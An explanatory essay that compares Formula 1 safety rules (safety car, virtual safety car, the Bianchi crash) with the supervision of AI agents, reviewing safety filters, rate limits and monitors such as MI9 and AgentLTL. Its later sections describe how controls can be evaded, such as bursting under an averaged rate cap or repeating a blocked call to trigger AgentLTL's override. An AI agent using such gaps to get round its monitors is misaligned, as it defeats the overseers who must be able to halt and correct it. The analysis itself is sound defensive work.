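- It replaced "any" with "all", as Formula 1's *FIA make changes to safety car rules ahead of 2022 F1 season* (2022) reported, and had software list the lapped cars.
- The safety car now comes in at the end of the lap after the message telling lapped cars to overtake. Officials no longer wait for the last of them to pass the leader.
- A remote operations centre in Geneva can advise race control on the rules, but it cannot overrule a decision.
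- The inquiry found that the calls from team bosses had distracted Masi when he most needed to concentrate, and it recommended restricting them.
- Two officials replaced Masi, taking turns as race director.

If the race director had followed the timing rule, a message on lap 57 would have kept the safety car out until the end of lap 58, and Hamilton would have won the title. The race director can extend that wait if the track is still dangerous, but has no power under the rule to shorten it.

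Nobody seriously disputed the decision to send the safety car out. The danger was visible, and race control acted within seconds, before it could work out who would gain. By the time of the release, the order was fixed, everyone knew which tyres each driver had, and two teams were pressing their case over the radio. Masi had to judge whether the track was clear, but that did not settle which cars should restart where. A rule settled in advance can protect an official from such pressure by the teams, if it covers the case.

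GPblog's *Lapped cars may now overtake rule ammended to prevent Verstappen-like situations* describes a later revision to the rule's wording, made after Oliver Bearman came out ahead of Verstappen during a safety car period in Australia and Verstappen had to ask his team what would happen next. The rule now specifies when officials decide which cars count as lapped. But the race director still decides whether it is safe to let those cars overtake, and near the end of a race that decision could determine the winner.

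## The 2014 Suzuka crash and the virtual safety car

In 2014 Formula 1 had no intermediate measure between double yellow flags, which left each driver to choose a speed, and the full safety car with its side effects. At that year's Japanese Grand Prix, at Suzuka, race control used double yellows while a crane removed a crashed car. Jules Bianchi lost control at the same corner, hit the crane and later died of his injuries. Formula 1 then adopted the virtual safety car, which slows all the cars without gathering them into a queue.

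### Two crashes at the same corner

A typhoon passing nearby had soaked the circuit, and heavy rain returned in the closing laps. The light was also fading because the organisers had refused to start the race earlier. On lap 42, Adrian Sutil slid off at Turn 7 and hit the tyre barrier. Marshals waved double yellow flags, and a mobile crane came out to lift his car away.

The FIA appointed a ten-person panel to investigate the crash. According to its published summary, the FIA's *Accident Panel* (2014), water draining onto the track at Turn 7 and flowing downhill along it abruptly narrowed the drier strip that drivers were using. Sutil lost control there, and Bianchi did too a lap later. Bianchi over-corrected as the rear of his car slid. He left the track earlier than Sutil had and headed toward a different part of the barrier, with the crane in his path. His car went under the back of the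 crane, and his helmet struck its sloping underside. He died in July 2015.

According to FIA crash data, Jules Bianchi was travelling at 213 km/h when he lost control and 123 km/h when he hit the crane 2.61 seconds later. The panel put the impact speed at 126 km/h. No official could have detected the slide, made a decision and signalled to him in that time. Any useful intervention had to come in the roughly two minutes between Adrian Sutil's crash and Bianchi's.

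The car weighed 700 kg and the crane 6,500 kg. If the two had locked together and rolled freely, they would have moved at about 12 km/h, so the car would have lost nine-tenths of its speed almost at once. The panel considered enclosing the cockpit or fitting skirts to cranes, but rejected both because a Formula 1 car has too little structure to absorb such an impact. It said that trying to make these collisions survivable was "fundamentally wrong". The only acceptable course was to keep cars from reaching a crane or the marshals around it.

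### A signal with no defined speed

The panel found that Bianchi "did not slow sufficiently" to avoid losing control at the same point as Sutil. It said that if drivers obey double yellow flags, nobody should be in immediate danger. It also judged that officials had followed the regulations, consistent with their handling of 384 earlier incidents. Without hindsight, the panel saw no apparent reason to send out the safety car.

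One objection is that this blames Bianchi for misjudging a speed that double yellows did not define. A driver who slowed more than his rivals also lost time to them. The standard is circular too, because a crash under double yellows is taken as proof that the driver was going too fast, while a driver who passes at the same speed without crashing appears to have complied. The summary does not compare Bianchi's speed with those of the other drivers who passed the flags, so it does not show whether he was unusually fast. If most of them were going about as fast, the flags were failing to slow the field, and Bianchi happened to be the driver who lost control.

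The panel has a reasonable defence. A driver who is ready to stop, as double yellows require, should be well below the speed at which the car starts to slide, and a professional knows that a wet track calls for extra care. The panel also wrote that no single factor caused the crash. It listed Bianchi's speed as one contributor, alongside the water, the position of the crane and a fault in his car's software.

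The panel came close to conceding the objection in its first recommendation, which was that the clerk of the course impose a speed limit wherever marshals show double yellows. It wanted the rule in force across international circuit racing in 2015. That would have taken the choice of speed away from the driver. The finding about Bianchi's speed is probably right as a description of the crash, but it is much weaker as an explanation because it doesn't show why a trained driver thought his speed was acceptable.

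The panel's verdict on race control is harder to assess. Most of its members held FIA posts, and one was a race director in endurance racing, so they were judging decisions by colleagues. Galvão Bueno, lead commentator for Brazil's TV Globo, called the failure to use the safety car the worst mistake he had seen in 40 years of Formula 1. Mika Salo, a former driver and one of the stewards that day, and Charlie Whiting, the race director, both defended the decision. Whiting said the facts presented to him had not justified a safety car.

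An amateur video caused a separate argument because it showed a marshal waving a green flag at the crash site. Several commentators concluded that the marshal had done nothing wrong. The green flag only marks the end of the restriction, and a camera can easily catch both the flag and the wreck in one shot.

### The engine cut that did not work

Bianchi pressed the throttle and brake together, using both feet, during the two seconds his car took to leave the track and cross the run-off area. Formula 1 cars carried software called FailSafe that should have overridden the throttle and cut the engine in this situation.

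FailSafe did neither on Bianchi's car because it was inhibited by the Torque Coordinator, the program that ran the car's brake-by-wire system. Brake-by-wire controls the rear brakes electronically rather than through a direct hydraulic link. Bianchi's team, Marussia, had its own design of the system, which the panel concluded was incompatible with the FailSafe settings.

The panel could not reliably estimate how much this affected the speed of the impact. It suggested that Bianchi may also have been distracted by what was happening and by his locked front wheels, and so have been unable to steer around the crane. It recommended a review of safety-critical software and of ways to check its integrity.

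Each program may have worked as its designers intended. The fault lay in how they interacted, so a test of FailSafe alone could easily have missed it. The mechanism that halts an AI agent could fail in the same way. A stop command may work in a test but fail in use because another component restarts the agent, or because an earlier call started a job that runs separately. A developer can find such conflicts only by testing the halt on the complete system while it is running.

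### How the virtual safety car works

Formula 1 acted without waiting for the panel. Autosport's *Jules Bianchi crash* reported that the championship had tried the virtual safety car at the last three races of 2014 and had already approved it for 2015.

Under a virtual safety car, each driver must stay slower than a reference time. The car's electronics compare the time the driver has taken to reach each point on the track with the reference for that point, and a display in the cockpit shows the difference, which drivers call the delta:

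> delta = driver's elapsed time − reference time

The driver has to keep the delta at zero or above. A positive delta means the car is running later than the reference, while a negative one means it is too far ahead and must slow down.

Suppose a lap normally takes 100 seconds and the reference corresponds to an average speed 35% lower (a round figure for illustration, not one from the current rules). The lap then takes 100 ÷ 0.65, or about 154 seconds. Adding 35% to the time would give 135 seconds, which is only a 26% cut in speed. On a circuit as long as Suzuka (5.8 km), the average speed would fall from 209 km/h to 136 km/h.

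A cut of that size more than halves the sideways grip a car needs to stay on a given line through a corner. The grip needed rises with the square of the car's speed, so at 65% of the speed it needs only 42% as much. The benefit is smaller than this suggests, because a Formula 1 car gets much of its grip from air pressing it onto the track, and that force also weakens as the car slows. Even so, a driver entering Turn 7 at 138 km/h instead of 213 km/h would have been much less likely to slide off.

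The virtual safety car avoids some of the unfairness of the real one because all the drivers slow by the same proportion. A 10-second lead grows to about 15 seconds while everyone is slow, because the same distance takes longer to cover, and returns to about 10 seconds once racing resumes.

The virtual safety car is less useful to marshals. With 22 cars spread evenly around a 154-second lap, one passes every 7 seconds, so marshals never get a long gap in which to work. Race control therefore still needs the full safety car for the worst dangers.

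The main benefit of the virtual safety car may be that race control can order a slowdown sooner. A race director who is reluctant to disrupt the whole race for one stranded car has less reason to delay a measure that preserves the gaps between cars. Race control took 17 seconds to deploy the full safety car in Abu Dhabi in 2021, so the two minutes at Suzuka would have been ample time to deploy a virtual one.

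### Slow on average, fast past the wreck

The original virtual safety car had a loophole. The delta adds up over distance, so a driver who had gone slower than necessary could legally speed up until it returned to zero. Drivers had good reason to do this, since they lost any unused time to their rivals, and the calculation did not stop them from speeding up beside the wreck.

Suppose the reference speed is 144 km/h. A driver brakes hard when the virtual safety car begins and covers the first 1,200 m at 108 km/h. That takes 40 seconds, 10 more than the reference time of 30, so the delta is +10 seconds. The hazard is somewhere in the next 1,200 m, where the reference time is also 30 seconds. The driver can now cover that stretch in 20 seconds, at an average of 216 km/h, without the delta falling below zero. At that speed, the car passes the hazard slightly faster than Bianchi was going when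 he lost control.

Stewards could still have punished that driver for ignoring the yellow flags, if marshals were waving them, but they would have had to judge afterwards whether the driver had slowed enough. The virtual safety car was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

The FIA later added a separate, lower limit inside double yellow zones. According to RacingNews365 and GPFans, it took effect at a Monaco Grand Prix, probably in 2023. Olivier Hulot, the FIA's head of Formula 1 electronics, said that when a driver enters such a zone during a virtual safety car, the display resets to zero and starts counting against the lower limit. RacingNews365 reported that the same reset applies under a full safety car and that drivers see a warning before they reach the zone.

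The reset cancels the 10 seconds saved earlier. It doesn't fix the speed at every moment, because, as Hulot said, the principle inside the zone is the same as before. If the zone is 1,200 m long and its limit corresponds to 90 km/h, the driver must take at least 48 seconds to cross it. Someone who did the first half at 72 km/h could do the second half at 120. The table compares the two versions with a fixed cap such as Code 60, using the same imaginary driver:

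| Rule | Fastest legal speed in the hazard zone |
|---|---|
| One running count for the whole lap | 216 km/h throughout |
| Count reset at the zone, with a 90 km/h average | 120 km/h in the second half, after 72 km/h in the first |
| Fixed cap of 90 km/h | 90 km/h |

A shorter zone leaves less room for this because drivers have less distance over which to save time. A fixed cap leaves no room for it, but is safe only if every driver obeys it.

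The local limit was close to what the panel had recommended in 2014. Formula 1 adopted a slowdown for the whole circuit within months, but if the 2023 date is right, it took more than eight years to add a limit where the danger was. Double yellows still require some judgement even with the limit, and the FIA's 2026 guidelines still give stewards the 15% test for deciding whether a driver slowed enough.

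### Average limits on an agent

Capping an agent's average rate of action creates the same loophole. Suppose the cap is 720 tool calls an hour, an average of 12 a minute. An agent that does nothing for 50 minutes can then make all 720 calls in the last 10 and stay within its limit. A reviewer who expected 12 calls a minute would face 72 a minute during that burst.

Agents build up this kind of allowance because they spend so much time waiting for people. If a cap on the average rate includes that waiting time, an agent that works for only a fifth of the session, as Anthropic estimates for Claude, can run at five times the capped rate whenever it is active.

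Programmers usually deal with bursts by limiting how much unused allowance can build up. In a common design called a token bucket, permissions accumulate at a steady rate until the bucket is full, and each call uses one. The most calls an agent can make in a given time is then:

> maximum calls = bucket size + rate × time

An agent with a refill rate of 12 calls a minute and a bucket of 20 can make at most 32 calls in any minute, however long it has been idle. With no limit on the bucket, it could make 612 calls in the minute after a 50-minute wait.

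The equivalent of the Monaco rule would be a reset triggered by what the agent is about to do. When the agent first tries to delete files, move money or change a live system, the monitor could empty the bucket and apply a much lower rate for as long as that access lasts. Ordinary work, such as reading documents, could continue at full speed.

The comparison is limited because a car passing a wreck at 60 km/h is less dangerous than one passing at 200, but deleting the wrong database does the same damage however long the agent waited first. A monitor that counts only calls would also miss how much each call does, since a single call can run a script that deletes 10,000 files. Slowing an agent helps when harm builds up over many actions, or when the delay gives a reviewer time to step in. When one action could do serious and irreversible damage, the monitor needs to hold that call until a person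 or an automated system has checked it.

### Madrid, September 2026

The virtual safety car preserves the gaps between cars on the track, but like the full safety car, it reduces the time a driver loses by stopping for tyres. This reduction decided the Spanish Grand Prix in Madrid on 13 September 2026 and started a debate about the rule.

Lando Norris started from pole position and had built a considerable lead over Kimi Antonelli when Lance Stroll's car stopped. Race control announced the virtual safety car five seconds after Norris passed the entrance to the pits, according to Lenta.ru's *Комиссия «Формулы-1» обсудит изменение правил VSC* (2026). His rivals made their compulsory tyre stops while the field was slow. Norris made his after racing had resumed and lost the full 25 seconds. Antonelli won, Max Verstappen was second and Norris recovered to third.

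442's *El Virtual Safety Car bajo la lupa tras el GP de España* (2026) reported that the rivals had saved almost 20 of those 25 seconds. That looks high, because cutting speeds by 35% makes a stretch of track take 54% longer, so saving 20 seconds would require the part of the lap alongside the pits to take about 37 seconds at racing speed. A double yellow zone on that stretch would have increased the saving, since cars have to go even slower through one. Even a saving of 8 or 10 seconds can easily change the order at the front.

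Norris called the rules unfair (Larkam, 2026, *"Insanely unlucky" Lando Norris lambasts F1's virtual safety car rules*). His team boss at McLaren, Andrea Stella, supported a review, though both men had just lost a likely win. Nico Rosberg, the 2016 champion, had less at stake. He put the result down to bad luck and said the same driver would benefit from luck on another day (F1VILÁG, 2026, *Rosberg szabályt változtatna Norris madridi balszerencséje után*). He had no objection to the virtual safety car itself, but thought the pit stop rules were worth changing. He suggested either closing the pit lane during a virtual safety car or lowering the speed limit there (Pallero, 2026, *La victoria que perdió Norris abrió un debate sobre el reglamento*).

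Closing the pit lane worked badly in 2008, when it helped to make Renault's deliberate crash in Singapore worth staging. It would probably work better under a virtual safety car. Teams no longer refuel during races, so nobody would run out of fuel while waiting, and the field doesn't bunch up, so a driver who had stopped just beforehand would not gain by catching up with the leaders. Officials would still need an exception for cars with punctures or damage, and teams would have an incentive to interpret it broadly. A lower speed limit in the pits would avoid that problem, because damaged cars could still come in. It would also make stops take longer while the track was slow, which would cancel much of the time saved by stopping then.

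442 raised a third possibility, extending the virtual safety car so that every driver has the same opportunity to stop. If it always lasted at least a full lap, Norris could have stopped when he next came round and lost less time than in a normal stop. But race control would then sometimes have to keep the field slow after the danger had gone. In *Is Formula 1's VSC problem actually fixable?* (2026), Elizalde argues that no version of the rule is fair to everyone. That may be true, but under some versions a driver's result depends less on where they are when another car breaks down.

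Lenta.ru, citing The Race, expected the question to go before Formula 1's Sporting Advisory Committee. The Formula 1 Commission, which brings together the FIA, the teams and the championship's commercial operator, met in London on 21 September. Stefano Domenicali, who had sat on the panel that investigated Bianchi's crash, co-chaired it.

Formula 1's *Regulatory changes for 2026 and 2027 agreed at latest F1 Commission meeting* does not mention the virtual safety car. It refers to minor changes to the 2026 sporting rules without listing them, so a small adjustment to the virtual safety car is possible, but there is no sign that the commission adopted any of the proposals made after Madrid. The commission did agree to replace the current three-hour limit with a fixed time by which all racing must end when rain or something else disrupts a race. If officials set that time well before dusk, the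 change could address another of the panel's concerns from 2014, that delays could push a race into failing light. The FIA's World Motor Sport Council must still approve the change.

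## Early correction against last-moment override in simulated racing

Race control slows every car by the same rule, whatever each driver is doing. Software inside a car can change one driver's steering or braking without affecting the rest of the field, but its designers have to choose how early it should step in. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested two designs with people driving a simulated race car. One waited until the last moment and then took over, while the other started earlier with small corrections.

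Both designs are safety filters, programs that sit between the driver's controls and the car and change any input that would lead to failure, which in this study meant leaving the track or hitting something. The researchers, from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, used Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. They called the conventional design a last-resort safety filter and their own a human-centered safety filter, which could more plainly be called a gradual filter.

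### How each filter chooses an action

Both filters need to estimate how much danger an action would lead to, and the distance to the nearest wall is a poor guide. A car at 200 km/h that can brake at 15 m/s² needs 103 m to stop. If it is heading for a wall 80 m away with no room to steer around it, a crash is already unavoidable.

The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict further ahead. For each state of the car and each possible action, it estimates the closest the car would come to failure if it took that action and then drove as safely as possible. A negative score means that even perfect driving afterwards could not prevent a failure. The network learned by trial and error in the simulator, without equations for the tyres or suspension.

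The last-resort filter uses this score as a switch. The driver has full control while the car can still be saved. When the car is about to cross the boundary, the filter replaces the driver's input with the safest action it can find, however much that differs from what the driver was doing.

The gradual filter also limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. d’Oleire Uquillas, in *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn’t Drive You Off the Track*, Princeton's summary of the work, describes the calculation as choosing the action closest to the driver's that keeps safety from falling too quickly. In the usual notation for this kind of rule:

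> choose a to minimise ‖a − d‖, subject to Q(s, a) ≥ k × V(s)

- s is the current state, such as the car's position, direction and speed.
- d is the driver's input, and a is the action the filter sends to the car.
- ‖a − d‖ is the distance between the two, so a small value means a small correction.
- Q(s, a) is the estimated safety score of taking action a in state s.
- V(s) is the highest score any action could achieve from that state, or max Q(s, a) over all a.
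- k is a number from 0 up to 1, the share of the margin that must remain after each step.

Engineers call a score used this way a control barrier function. If V(s) is positive, at least one action always meets the condition, because the safest action has a score of V(s).

Suppose k is 0.9, so the car may lose at most a tenth of its margin in one step, and the driver keeps steering in a way that would cost 30 cm of margin each time. (These numbers are for illustration.) The filters would respond as follows:

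| Margin now | Loss the gradual filter permits | Gradual filter's correction | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 40 cm | None | No action |
| 2 m | 20 cm | Saves 10 cm | No action |
| 1 m | 10 cm | Saves 20 cm | No action |
| 20 cm | 2 cm | Saves 28 cm | Takes over |

At the fastest permitted rate, a 4 m margin falls to about 1.4 m after ten steps and 0.5 m after twenty. The margin never reaches zero, so in theory the driver can approach the edge but can't cross it. That guarantee depends on the scores being right, and a neural network's estimates contain errors.

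Setting k to zero would make the filter wait until the edge, as the last-resort filter does, but it would still look for the smallest sufficient correction instead of the safest action. The two designs therefore differ both in when they intervene and in how much of the driver's input they keep.

### What 83 drivers did and felt

The researchers assigned each of 83 participants of varying skill to drive with no filter, the last-resort filter or the gradual filter. Everyone drove three sessions, and the filters operated only in the second. The researchers recorded collisions, departures from the track and the smoothness of the driving, and asked participants how safe, in control and satisfied they felt.

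With the gradual filter, failures in the second session fell almost to zero. The project page for *Safety with Agency* reports these comparisons, where "clearly" marks a statistically significant difference:

| Measure | Gradual filter against no filter | Gradual filter against last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions and track departures | Clearly fewer | Fewer, but not significantly |
| Confidence in the filter's safety | Clearly higher | Higher, but not significantly |
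| Sense of control | Lower, but not significantly | Clearly higher |
| Measured smoothness | No significant difference | Clearly smoother |
| Reported smoothness | Lower, but not significantly | Clearly higher |
| Satisfaction | Clearly higher | Clearly higher |

Drivers had fewer failures with the gradual filter than with no filter, but the study did not show that it prevented more failures than a last-moment override. It did improve on the override in comfort, control and satisfaction. It made large changes to drivers' inputs less often than the override did, which fits their reports of feeling more in control.

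*Safety with Agency* also concludes that the filter improved safety "without compromising human agency or comfort" relative to unassisted driving, but the evidence for this is weaker. Unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for both control and smoothness, and the conclusion relies on those differences not being statistically significant. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 28 people. A simple comparison of two groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is a large effect. The filter could therefore have moderately reduced drivers' control without the study detecting it. The same caution applies to d'Oleire Uquillas's statement that the gradual filter at least matched the last-resort filter on safety.

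The experiment also cannot show how much of the benefit came from intervening early. The researchers suggest that driving was smoother because the corrections built up gradually and because the filter stayed close to the driver's own input, which was already smooth. A third filter that waited until the last moment and then made the smallest sufficient correction would have helped separate these explanations. The gradual filter also showed drivers on screen how much it was changing each control, which may have made the corrections easier to accept.

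### Drivers who speed up when they have help

Early help can change how people drive. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, Melman, De Winter and Abbink (2017) asked 24 people to drive a simulated car 1.8 m wide along a winding lane 2.2 m wide, marked by cones. Each person drove with no help and with three kinds of guidance, felt as a force on the steering wheel.

People drove 7 km/h faster on average with continuous guidance than without it. They did not speed up significantly when the force came on only as the car was about to stray too far sideways, or when continuous guidance faded out between 125 and 130 km/h. The fade-out removed the help from anyone who used it to go faster. All three versions improved lane-keeping.

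The gradual filter differs slightly from continuous guidance because it does nothing while the margin is ample. If its users drove more aggressively in the second session, the near-zero failure count already includes that effect. But one session cannot show how people would drive after months of quiet corrections. A company whose monitor kept repairing its agents' mistakes could adapt similarly, giving the agents wider permissions than it would otherwise have risked.

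### Safety filters for agents

Jaime Fernández Fisac, who supervised the racing study, also co-supervised *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025), which tried to build safety filters for language-model agents. It used the same kind of forward-looking score as the racing study but returned to the last-moment design. The filter lets the agent act until the score predicts failure, then substitutes its own action.

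In one test the agent steered a simulated vehicle around obstacles by answering multiple-choice questions about which way to turn. The researchers compared their filter with a monitor that had learned only to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, and that stopped the run if so. The monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation before the crash, and a real vehicle at speed can't be taken off the road that way. No more vehicles reached their destination with the monitor than without it.

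Adding a recovery program to the short-sighted monitor barely helped. One of the recovery programs tested brought the vehicle safely to its goal in 82% of runs when it drove the whole way, but when it had to wait for the monitor's signal, there was often no safe way out by the time it took over. This is stronger evidence for early detection than the racing study, because late alarms here led to the loss of vehicles and not just a less comfortable ride.

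The filter that Pandya and colleagues built had a related weakness. It overestimated how well it could recover, so it detected only 56% of the actions from which its recovery program would fail. A filter that makes this mistake acts too late if it waits until the last moment. Correcting early leaves some room for error, which may be the strongest reason to prefer it for agents.

In the second test, an agent had a $50 budget and an overfull shopping cart. It could remove at most five items before checkout, so it had to plan which ones to remove. The filter's model brought seven of eight carts under budget, compared with five for the same model without the safety training, but a difference of two carts out of eight is weak evidence that the training helped. GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, also brought seven under budget without special training.

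Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions end in harm. The method suits driving and budgets because metres and dollars are natural measures of the distance to failure. It is hard to measure how close an agent is to leaking a password, and the agent may seem far from doing so until the moment it sends the password.

### Steering by degrees and deleting a file

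If a steering angle of 12 degrees is unsafe, the filter can try 11.5, but a call to delete a file has no intermediate version to try. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of ways to keep learning systems within proven limits, treats continuous and discrete actions separately because methods for restricting continuous actions do not transfer easily to discrete ones.

The gradual filter's formula also requires a measure of distance between actions. The closest safe alternative to deleting a folder might be moving it to the recycle bin or deleting only its oldest files. Which is closer depends on why the user wanted the folder gone, and a monitor may not have that information.

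Some tool calls do include a quantity that a monitor could reduce, for example by letting an agent email 10 customers before allowing the other 9,990. But the reduced action isn't always useful, since paying a tenth of an invoice does not settle it. A limit on how fast the margin may fall can also block harmless actions that use much of the margin at once. Suppose an agent has $50 for non-refundable purchases and may spend at most 20% of the remaining budget on each one. It could spend up to $10 on the first purchase and, if it did, up to $8 on the next. If the user asked for a single $45 item, the rule would forbid it, although the agent could afford it.

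Developers can also intervene before the agent chooses an action. *BarrierSteer* (2026) applies a barrier condition to a language model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally while generating text. These numbers can shift by small amounts. However, this method requires access to the model's internals, and a slightly different hidden state may still produce the same call to delete a file.

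Correction is easiest before the call runs. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, the information and beliefs it has built up, from the changes it has made to the world. A developer can always roll back the context by cutting off the later part of the record, but whether the changes can be undone depends on what the agent did.

Saving a copy first makes some all-or-nothing actions less final. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it, and no outsider who has already seen or acted on the change. Restoration can cause damage even when all three are met. In their file tests, restoring the saved copy also erased legitimate edits that someone else made after the agent's. A program that merged the versions preserved those edits if they were in separate paragraphs,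 but left overlapping edits unresolved.

Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 agent tools by the most serious effect each can have. They gave 333 the mildest rating, which mostly means the tool only reads information. They put 115 of the other 203 in the most severe class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI assistant's help, he agreed with only 75 of the ratings and made 67 more severe. A saved copy may not help with tools in the most severe class, so a monitor would still have to hold those calls.

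## Agent monitors with several levels of response

Four systems for supervising agents can do more than allow or block a single call. MI9, designed by staff at the bank Barclays, restricts an agent in stages. AgentLTL checks the order of an agent's calls and gives each rule its own severity. LEASH passes a struggling agent's task to a stronger agent. The auto mode in Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, blocks risky actions and brings in the user after repeated blocks. Only auto mode is in everyday use, and the evidence for the other three comes from benchmarks and simulations.

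### MI9: restricting an agent in stages

Stopping an agent suddenly can itself do damage. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, give the example of a trading agent halted partway through its work, which may leave the bank holding a risky position that the remaining trades would have offset. They therefore propose four levels of containment:

1. Closer monitoring: the agent carries on, but the monitor records more and a person checks high-risk decisions.
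2. Planning intervention: the agent finishes its current task but cannot make new plans or change its goals until a person has reviewed it.
3. Tool restriction: the agent loses some tools or keeps them in a read-only form.
4. Execution isolation: the agent moves to a simulated environment, where tool calls return realistic results but change nothing outside.

Termination is a last resort for critical violations that these levels have failed to contain. Isolation already protects the outside world much as a halt would, and it lets staff see what the agent would have done next.

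MI9 works from a stream of recorded events. These include events in the agent's reasoning, such as setting a goal or reading its memory, as well as tool calls and contacts with people and other agents. How much MI9 can record depends on the framework the agent runs on. Some frameworks report each step of a plan, while others report little beyond tool calls, which makes a change of goal harder to detect.

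MI9 checks sequences of events by turning each rule into a finite-state machine, a program that moves between a fixed set of states as events arrive. In one example, a bank transfer moves the machine from "idle" to "pending approval". The machine accepts the sequence if a manager approves within 60 seconds and otherwise reports a violation. That rule may detect a missing approval only a minute after the agent has sent the money, so preventing the loss requires holding the transfer until the approval arrives. In another example, MI9 blocks a trade in this way until a person authorises it.

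Wang and colleagues say that events arriving late may cause the checker to miss a violation but never to report a false one. The transfer rule seems to be an exception. If the manager approves in time but the record reaches MI9 late, the checker could report that the approval is missing.

Drift detection looks for gradual changes that break no rule. MI9 compares an agent's recent mix of actions with its usual mix when pursuing the same goal, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

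> JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) = Σ P × log₂(P ÷ M)

P is the usual mix of calls, Q is the recent mix and M is the average of the two. The result runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. If an agent's calls change from 80% reads and 20% writes to 40% reads and 60% writes, the divergence is about 0.12. MI9 adjusts its thresholds to past variation because a given divergence is more alarming in an agent whose behaviour usually varies little. It treats drift as a risk factor, not a violation. A trading agent whose position sizes have been changing might get closer monitoring and a limit on position size until a person has reviewed it.

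A controller combines these signals to choose a level, and treats more capable agents more strictly. MI9 measures capability by scoring an agent from 0 to 3 on twelve criteria, such as whether it can set its own goals or remember earlier sessions, and dividing the total by 36. An agent above 0.75 belongs to the top tier. For a trading agent in that tier, Wang and colleagues suggest these triggers:

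- closer monitoring if it strays more than two standard deviations from its strategy
- tool restriction if it tries to trade an unauthorised instrument
- isolation if its position exceeds 150% of the limit

These are illustrations, and each organisation has to work out its own. The general formula picks the most probable level given the agent's tier, the context and the organisation's policy, but *MI9* does not explain how to estimate those probabilities. It gives even less detail on lifting restrictions. A manual review ends a planning intervention, but *MI9* states no procedure for returning an agent's tools or letting it out of isolation.

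The evaluation used 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 362 of them without an attack. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the monitoring logs and graded the results, so the test involved no real agents. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations. Two combinations of existing monitoring and policy tools detected 94.0% and 68.5%, but unlike MI9, neither used records of the agent's reasoning, which probably explains part of the difference. MI9 blocked only 57.8% of attempted violations, compared with 11.6% and 2.0% for the other two.

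MI9's reported false-positive rate, 0.0121%, is the share of detections that were false, not the share of harmless actions that MI9 blocked, so it is a poor measure of how often MI9 would disrupt legitimate work. If the rate is an average over all the scenarios, one false alarm among eight detections in a single scenario would be enough to produce it. The evaluation also does not compare the containment levels with one another, so it cannot show whether restricting an agent in stages works better than stopping it.

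### AgentLTL: a severity for each rule

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, test whether an agent follows a required procedure, whatever answer it reaches. They write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. For example:

> G(search → F cite)

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so the rule requires a citation at some point after every search. A monitor cannot enforce this rule during a run, because an agent that has not yet cited anything may still do so. It can enforce only rules that a sequence of calls can violate permanently, such as a ban on a particular tool or a requirement to act within five steps. AgentLTL checks the other rules after the run.

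Before each call runs, the monitor adds it provisionally to the record of calls so far and checks the result against every enforceable rule. If nothing is broken, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the monitor applies the severity attached to the broken rule:

| Severity | Does the call run? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate | Yes | The monitor logs a warning |
| Block and warn | No | The agent receives a warning and can try again, without limit |
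| Soft block | No | The agent receives an error and can try again, but the run ends after a set number of blocked attempts |
| Hard stop | No | The run ends at once |

The published algorithm responds to the first broken rule it finds. If a call breaks two rules, the agent may get the milder response unless the designers put the rules with the most severe responses first.

Block and warn also has an override. If the agent's next call is identical to the blocked one, with the same tool and arguments, the monitor treats the repetition as deliberate and lets the call run. If the agent changes anything and the call still breaks the rule, the monitor blocks it again. The override lets an agent get past a mistaken rule without waiting for a person. But an agent intent on a harmful action could also get past the monitor by repeating the call, and so could an agent with a fault that makes it repeat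 failed calls. The override is therefore unsuitable for anything dangerous, even though agents used it after only about 2% of blocks.

These blocks need no release rule, because each applies to a single call and the agent can continue as soon as it proposes an acceptable one. A run that ends after repeated soft blocks does not resume.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on procedures of up to 50 calls, such as loops and branching choices. The tools did simple arithmetic, so a blocked call could not damage anything. Each model completed 360 runs without intervention, 360 with block and warn, and 360 with soft blocks that ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The score for following the procedure was:

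> compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules ÷ weight of all rules)

In one of their tasks the weights add up to 46.5, so breaking a single rule of weight 4 gives a compliance score of 0.91, or 91%. Rules about the order of calls carry the most weight. The results, in percentages, were:

| Model | Compliance: no intervention | Block and warn | Soft block | Correct answers: no intervention | Block and warn | Soft block |
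|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 62 | 72 | 62 | 33 | 30 | 28 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79 | 96 | 88 | 51 | 91 | 50 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87 | 83 | 80 | 43 | 40 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 | 87 | 53 | 56 | 79 | 33 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91 | 90 | 94 | 99 | 84 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74 | 82 | 74 | 94 | 71 | 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83 | 89 | 72 | 83 | 77 | 60 |
| Average | 76 | 85 | 75 | 65 | 67 | 52 |

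Block and warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. Accuracy fell for five models, and the small average gain comes from large improvements in the other two, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Elkoussy and Perez's figures therefore do not support their statement that block and warn improved accuracy for most models.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell the most, from 94% to 71%. Without intervention, it often reached the right answer while breaking the procedure, so the monitor may have been blocking shortcuts that worked. Retrying blocked calls may also have used up some of each run's limited number of calls. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on why the procedure exists. In a hospital, a required check for dangerous drug combinations may be worth some unfinished tasks.

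Soft blocks reduced correct answers for all seven models, since a run that has ended can't recover. Average compliance was also slightly lower with soft blocks than with no intervention.

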